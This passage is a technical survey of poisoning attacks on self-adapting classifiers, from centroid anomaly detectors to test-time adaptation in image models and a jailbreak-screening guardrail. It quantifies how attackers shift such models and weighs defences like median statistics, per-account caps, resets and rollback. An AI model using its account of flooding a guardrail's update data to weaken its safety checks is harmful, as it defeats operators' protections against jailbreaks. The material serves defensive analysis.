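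## Can an attacker turn the adaptation against the model?

A classifier that learns from its own traffic also learns from whatever attackers send it. How far attackers can shift the classifier depends on how fast it adapts and, even more, on how much of the update data they supply.

### Steering a running average

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated the damage exactly for a very simple detector. It keeps the average c of ordinary inputs, called the centroid, and flags any input further from c than a fixed radius r. Whenever it accepts an input x, it updates the centroid:

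c ← c + (x − c)/n

Here n is the window size, and keeping it fixed makes older inputs count for less and less. The attacker wants the detector to accept an input far outside the radius. Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker knows how the detector works and where its centroid is, and can add inputs but not change or delete anyone else's.

The attacker's best strategy is to send inputs that lie on the boundary, in the direction of the target. Each input is one radius, r, from the centroid, so it moves the centroid by r/n. If the attacker supplies every update and n is 100, then 100 inputs move the centroid by one radius and 500 move it by five. A target that started six radii from the centroid is now on the boundary, and the detector accepts it.

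A detector is much harder to move if its centroid is the average of all the inputs it has seen. If the centroid starts as the average of n ordinary inputs, i attack inputs can move it by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. With n = 100, an attacker needs at least 100(e⁵ − 1), or about 14,700, inputs to move it five radii.

But such a detector also adapts more and more slowly to real changes. Suppose ordinary data shifts little enough that the detector still accepts it. With a fixed window of 100, the centroid covers 90% of the shift after about 230 inputs. With a window of 1,000, it needs about 2,300. The larger window also increases the number of inputs needed for the five-radius attack from 500 to 5,000, so it slows the attacker and legitimate adaptation by the same factor of ten.

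The detector can also store all n points and choose which one to discard when a new one arrives. Discarding a random point gives the same result on average. Discarding the stored point nearest to the new one keeps the stored points varied, but the centroid still moved at a steady rate when Kloft and Laskov simulated this with 100 points in 2 to 100 dimensions. In high dimensions it moved faster than with the simple update.

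### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

An attacker usually competes with ordinary users, whose inputs pull the centroid back. Suppose a share ν of the inputs comes from the attacker, and the centroid has already moved D radii. The next attack input moves it forward by 1/n radii, while an ordinary input moves it back by D/n on average. These effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so on average the centroid can't move further than

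D = ν/(1 − ν)

| Attacker's share of the inputs | Limit on the average movement |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 radii |
| 10% | 0.11 radii |
| 20% | 0.25 radii |
| 50% | 1 radius |
| 83% | 5 radii |

This limit doesn't depend on the window size n. An attacker with a 10% share gets halfway to the limit after about 77 inputs in total if the window is 100, and after about 770 if it is 1,000. A larger window therefore gives the operator more time to notice the attack, but only reducing the attacker's share lowers the limit.

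An attacker's influence depends on their share of the update data, which can be much larger than their share of the traffic. If the guardrail learned only from prompts it had flagged, an attacker who sent 1,090 harmless prompts a day and had them all flagged would supply half of the update data but only about 0.1% of the traffic.

The limit also assumes that the detector keeps accepting every ordinary input even after the centroid has moved, an assumption Kloft and Laskov themselves call artificial. In practice the detector would start rejecting some of these inputs, which would weaken the pull back towards the original position. However, the operator can count these false alarms. Suppose there is a single feature with a bell-shaped distribution, and the radius is three standard deviations. The detector normally rejects 0.27% of ordinary inputs, but 6.7% once the centroid has moved half a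 radius. An operator who stopped all updates when the false alarm rate passed 1% would stop the attacker at about 0.2 radii. Kloft and Laskov also analysed an attacker who has to keep the false alarm rate below a threshold, and found that this restriction makes poisoning much less effective.

### Malicious images in a shared batch

Image classifiers that recompute their normalisation statistics from each batch give an attacker a faster method. Every image in the batch affects the mean and standard deviation, and therefore how the network processes all the others. Suppose one feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across a batch of 200, and an attacker who controls 20 of the images raises their values by 10. The mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 3.2. Another user's image with a value of 0.5 was slightly above average before the attack, but its normalised value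 is now about −0.16, slightly below average.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, used this effect to make classifiers mislabel images the attacker had not altered. Their attacker knows the model's weights, can see the other images in the batch, and can submit any valid image. In the targeted version, the attacker picks somebody else's image and the wrong label the classifier should give it. The researchers tested this attack on six adaptation methods, including Tent, with batches of 200 corrupted ImageNet pictures.

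| Malicious images in the batch | Targeted attack success rate, across six methods |
|---|---|
| 5 | 58% to 81% |
| 10 | 93% to 99% |
| 20 | 100% |

Another version of the attack is meant to cause as many errors as possible. When the model adapted only by recomputing statistics, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on the other 180 from 47.8% to 79.0%.

Monitoring overall accuracy may not reveal a targeted attack. Wu and colleagues added a term to the attack to preserve accuracy on the images they weren't targeting. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on those images fell by only about two points, while the attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time. Inspecting the images may not help much either. On ImageNet, the attack was almost certain to succeed with 32 malicious images whose changes were too small to notice easily.

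These are worst-case results, because few attackers can see what other users have submitted. The attack also works only when inputs share a batch. Wu and colleagues point out that a method that adapts to each image separately isn't vulnerable to it, though such methods are usually less accurate. A guardrail built on a language model normally isn't vulnerable either, because its normalisation uses one input at a time, but it can still learn something harmful if an update changes its weights.

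### Replacing the mean with the median

*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses the batch's median instead of its mean. In the example above, the 20 raised values move the mean by 1 but the median by only about 0.14, because they move to the top of the list and shift its middle only slightly. Raising those values by 100 instead of 10 would move the mean by 10, but the median still by only about 0.14. Park and colleagues prove that a single malicious value can move the mean as far as the attacker likes, while the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious.

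That range can still be wide. The next table gives the largest shift in the median for a feature with a bell-shaped distribution, and the success rate of targeted attacks on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures in batches of 200.

| Malicious images | Largest shift in the median | Attack success with mean | Attack success with median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 standard deviations | 21.6% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 0.14 | 42.0% | 10.3% |
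| 40 | 0.32 | 84.0% | 19.2% |
| 60 | 0.57 | 96.7% | 26.8% |
| 80 | 0.97 | 99.5% | 38.3% |

The improvement was larger on corrupted ImageNet pictures, where using the median instead of the mean cut the success rate of attacks with 20 malicious images from 97.8% to 0.4%. When the attacker tried to cause as many errors as possible, the error rate fell from 81.5% with the mean to 69.7% with the median. The attacker in these tests knew the model, the defence and the true labels of the other images.

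Using the median slightly raised the classifier's error rate when there was no attack, from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet and from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10.

MedBN also remains partly vulnerable, because it still measures the spread of the values by averaging squared distances. In the example, the 20 raised values increase the measured standard deviation to about 3.3, much as they do with the ordinary method. Other users' values then shrink to less than a third of their proper size, though most stay on the correct side of the centre. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which gave strong protection but reduced accuracy substantially.

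Filtering by confidence helped much less. Two of the methods tested, ETA and SoTTA, skip predictions that the model is unsure about, but the model was usually confident about the malicious images. These made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% of what remained afterwards. A running average of the statistics over many batches worked better, reducing the targeted success rate on CIFAR-10 pictures from 83.9% to 18.2%. This was about as much as the median reduced it, and combining the two brought it down to 8.7%. However, like a larger window in Kloft and Laskov's detector, the running average adapts more slowly to real changes.

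Poisoning many batches in a row can do more damage than poisoning one, because Tent carries its updates forward. Tent's error rate on CIFAR-10 images was 28.1% when the attacker poisoned one batch and 35.7% when every batch was poisoned. With the median, the rates were 20.3% and 25.8%.

### Attackers who know less

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who knows only which adaptation method the operator uses and roughly what the training data looked like. The attacker can't see the model's weights, its answers or other users' inputs. For most adaptation methods, the attacker trains a substitute model and uses it to design the malicious images.

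One of their attacks, which needed no substitute model, targeted DUA, a method that keeps running averages of the normalisation statistics. Ten images with added random noise reduced DUA's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures from 76.2% to 41.8%.

DUA's update rule helps explain why ten images were enough. The first image gets a weight of about 10%, and the weight falls gradually towards 0.5% for later images. Ten malicious images therefore determine about 55% of the statistics if they arrive first, but only about 5% if they arrive after a long run of clean images. This makes the method easiest to poison just after deployment, when it adapts fastest.

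The order of the inputs also mattered in the experiments. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, DUA's accuracy was 44.4% when 500 clean images came first and 500 malicious ones followed, but it recovered to 66.2% when the malicious images came first. The classifier therefore recovers without intervention if the attacker stops, but it makes many more mistakes until enough clean images have arrived.

Cong and colleagues also tried four defences for test-time training, the method that adapts by predicting how a picture has been rotated. Reducing the number of colours, randomly resizing images and compressing images did not prevent the damage. Adversarial training prevented it, but lowered the model's accuracy and made each pass through the training data take about 13 times as long.

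Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that both earlier studies exaggerate the danger. Wu and colleagues let the attacker see other users' images and the model's current weights, while Cong and colleagues' main attack happens before any ordinary images arrive. In Su and colleagues' tests, the attacker has the original weights but not the current ones, can't see other users' images, and has to mix malicious images into the stream while the model is adapting.

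Their attacker trains a copy of the current model on the probabilities that the model returns for the attacker's own images. The attacker then uses the copy to design malicious images whose internal features are similar to those of ordinary images, which makes their effect more likely to carry over to other users. One version of the attack produces confident wrong predictions, and another produces very uncertain ones. The table gives error rates on other users' CIFAR-10 images, for which the model's error rate without adaptation was 43.8%. ROID, the last method listed, repeatedly averages the adapted weights with the original ones.

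| Method | No attack | Confident wrong predictions | Uncertain predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.1% | 17.5% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 17.0% |

Under attack, Tent did worse than the model that never adapted, while CoTTA and ROID kept nearly all of their benefit. None of the attacks that Su and colleagues tried, including earlier ones, raised the error rate of CoTTA or ROID above 21%. Attacks did more damage on ImageNet, where CoTTA's error rate rose from 62.5% to as much as 72.4% when the attacker concentrated the malicious images in a short period. That was still below the unadapted model's 82.0%.

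Hiding the current weights gave little protection. Against Tent, the attack with confident wrong predictions caused an error rate of 38.1% when the attacker used only the original weights, 54.1% with the copy, and 56.8% with the real current weights. Since the copy is trained on probabilities, returning only the predicted class would give the attacker less information to train it with.

These tests make more realistic assumptions about what the attacker knows than about how much the attacker can send. Half the stream was malicious, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range, which is easy to see. The malicious images also arrived in their own batches. The results therefore show how much damage lasting updates can do, but they don't contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that a few malicious images can disrupt a batch that also contains other users' images.

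Su and colleagues then added protections to entropy minimisation one at a time. Each of the first four rows below includes everything above it.

| Protection | Error, confident wrong predictions | Error, uncertain predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Skip uncertain inputs | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Require similar predictions on altered copies of each image | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Learn from a slowly averaged copy of the model | 20.2% | 19.8% |
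| Only restore random weights to their original values | 29.7% | 50.7% |

Skipping uncertain inputs helps much more against the attack that makes the model uncertain than against the one that makes it confidently wrong. Both attacks kept the same objectives when the protections changed, so an attacker who designed new malicious images against all the protections combined might do better.

### Support sets and response cycles

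A support set is like a very small window, so a single bad example carries a lot of weight. Even if an operator accepts only examples within a distance r of the current average, an attacker can move the average of a five-example set by r with only five bad examples in successive updates, compared with 5,000 for a set of 5,000 examples.

The median can help here too. In the earlier example with two features, five correctly labelled attacks had a mean of (7, 2), and replacing one of them with a mislabelled prompt at (2, −3) moved the mean to (6, 1). Taking the median of each feature separately gives (7, 2) even with the bad example included. But if a second mislabelled prompt at (2, −3) replaces the example at (7, 3), the median moves to (6, 1), and with three bad examples out of five it moves to (2, −3). The median is also less precise when every example is good. For five values from a bell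 curve, its typical error is about 20% larger than the mean's.

The operator could instead remove examples that look unlike the rest. This is hard to do reliably with only five examples, because a standard deviation estimated from the other four can easily be wrong by 40%. The filter may also remove a genuine variant of the attack, which could be the most useful example in the set.

Small sets are at least quick to check by hand. If each label has a 1% chance of being wrong, a set of five has about a 5% chance of containing a mistake. If a second, equally accurate reader checks the labels independently, the chance that a mistake gets past both readers is about 0.05%. The second check takes five readings, compared with 5,000 for a set of 5,000. Checking labels doesn't protect against a correctly labelled example that an attacker chose to mislead the model.

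Methods that fill their support sets with pseudo-labels lack even this check, and a bad example can do harm for as long as it stays in the set. Sheng and colleagues suspected this was why adversarial images lowered accuracy in their comparison of vision-language methods.

For language-model guardrails, research from 2026 found that attackers can poison the rapid-response cycle, causing both false alarms and missed attacks.

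### What protection costs

Robust statistics such as the median are barely affected by small groups of unusual inputs, whether or not an attacker sent them. If 30 of 200 pictures come from a camera in fog, the median mostly reflects the other 170, so the classifier adapts less to the fog. The problem is worse for the guardrail, since a new kind of jailbreak is also a tiny minority of its traffic. The operator needs another way to learn from new jailbreaks, such as labels from staff.

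Limiting how much any one source can contribute reduces the attacker's share of the pool. If staff draw from at most ten flagged prompts per account, someone who floods the guardrail with 1,090 harmless prompts from one account adds only ten to the pool. Staff then find about four attacks a day again, as long as the real attacks come from many different accounts. The limit does nothing if the attacker spreads the prompts over 109 accounts, so its value depends on how hard it is to open accounts. The limit also reduces what the operator learns from a large customer whose employees all share one account.

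An operator can protect an update by building a trusted reference set into it. Wu and colleagues did this by mixing the batch statistics with those from training. If the training statistics get 60% of the weight, a shift of one standard deviation in the batch mean shrinks to 0.4 standard deviations. With this weight and an adversarially trained model, attacks using 20 malicious images out of 200 succeeded about 20% of the time on ImageNet pictures. Giving the training statistics more weight reduced accuracy on corrupted pictures because the model could no longer adapt enough.

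The operator can also test each new version on reference examples before releasing it, but this catches only damage that the examples cover. The test would miss a targeted attack that changes the label of one image unless the set included that image or a very similar one. It would also miss poisoned batch statistics, because they affect only the current batch and are gone by the time of the test. A rule that compares each version only with the previous one, as Sangfor's does, lets an attacker spread the damage over several updates.

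Delaying an update gives staff time to examine the data, but it also keeps known gaps open for longer. If attackers need 40 hours to find a new jailbreak and each update takes 16 hours, holding the update for another 24 hours raises the share of time in which attackers have a working jailbreak from 29% to 50%. The operator could release urgent updates sooner and hold the rest, but attackers would then have a reason to make their poisoned examples look urgent. The operator can't delay adaptation within a batch, because its purpose is to improve the predictions on that batch.

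Regular resets limit how far an attacker can move the model between them. If Kloft and Laskov's detector has a window of 100 and returns to its original centroid after every 200 accepted inputs, an attacker who supplies all 200 can't move the centroid more than two radii. Each reset also erases what the detector has learned about real changes, so resets work best when it can relearn quickly and the original version is still reasonably accurate.

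Rolling back to an earlier version keeps more of what the classifier has learned, but the operator has to know when the poisoning began. The operator therefore needs a record of which inputs went into each update, as well as saved copies of the model. For a guardrail with 3 billion parameters, a month of daily copies takes about 180 gigabytes if each contains all the weights, or 240 megabytes if each contains only a low-rank correction. Going back ten days also reopens every gap that the guardrail closed in that time. An operator who retrains from the original model each time, as Sangfor does, can instead delete the bad examples and train once on everything else. For Sangfor, this would take about six hours, plus the time staff need to identify the bad examples.
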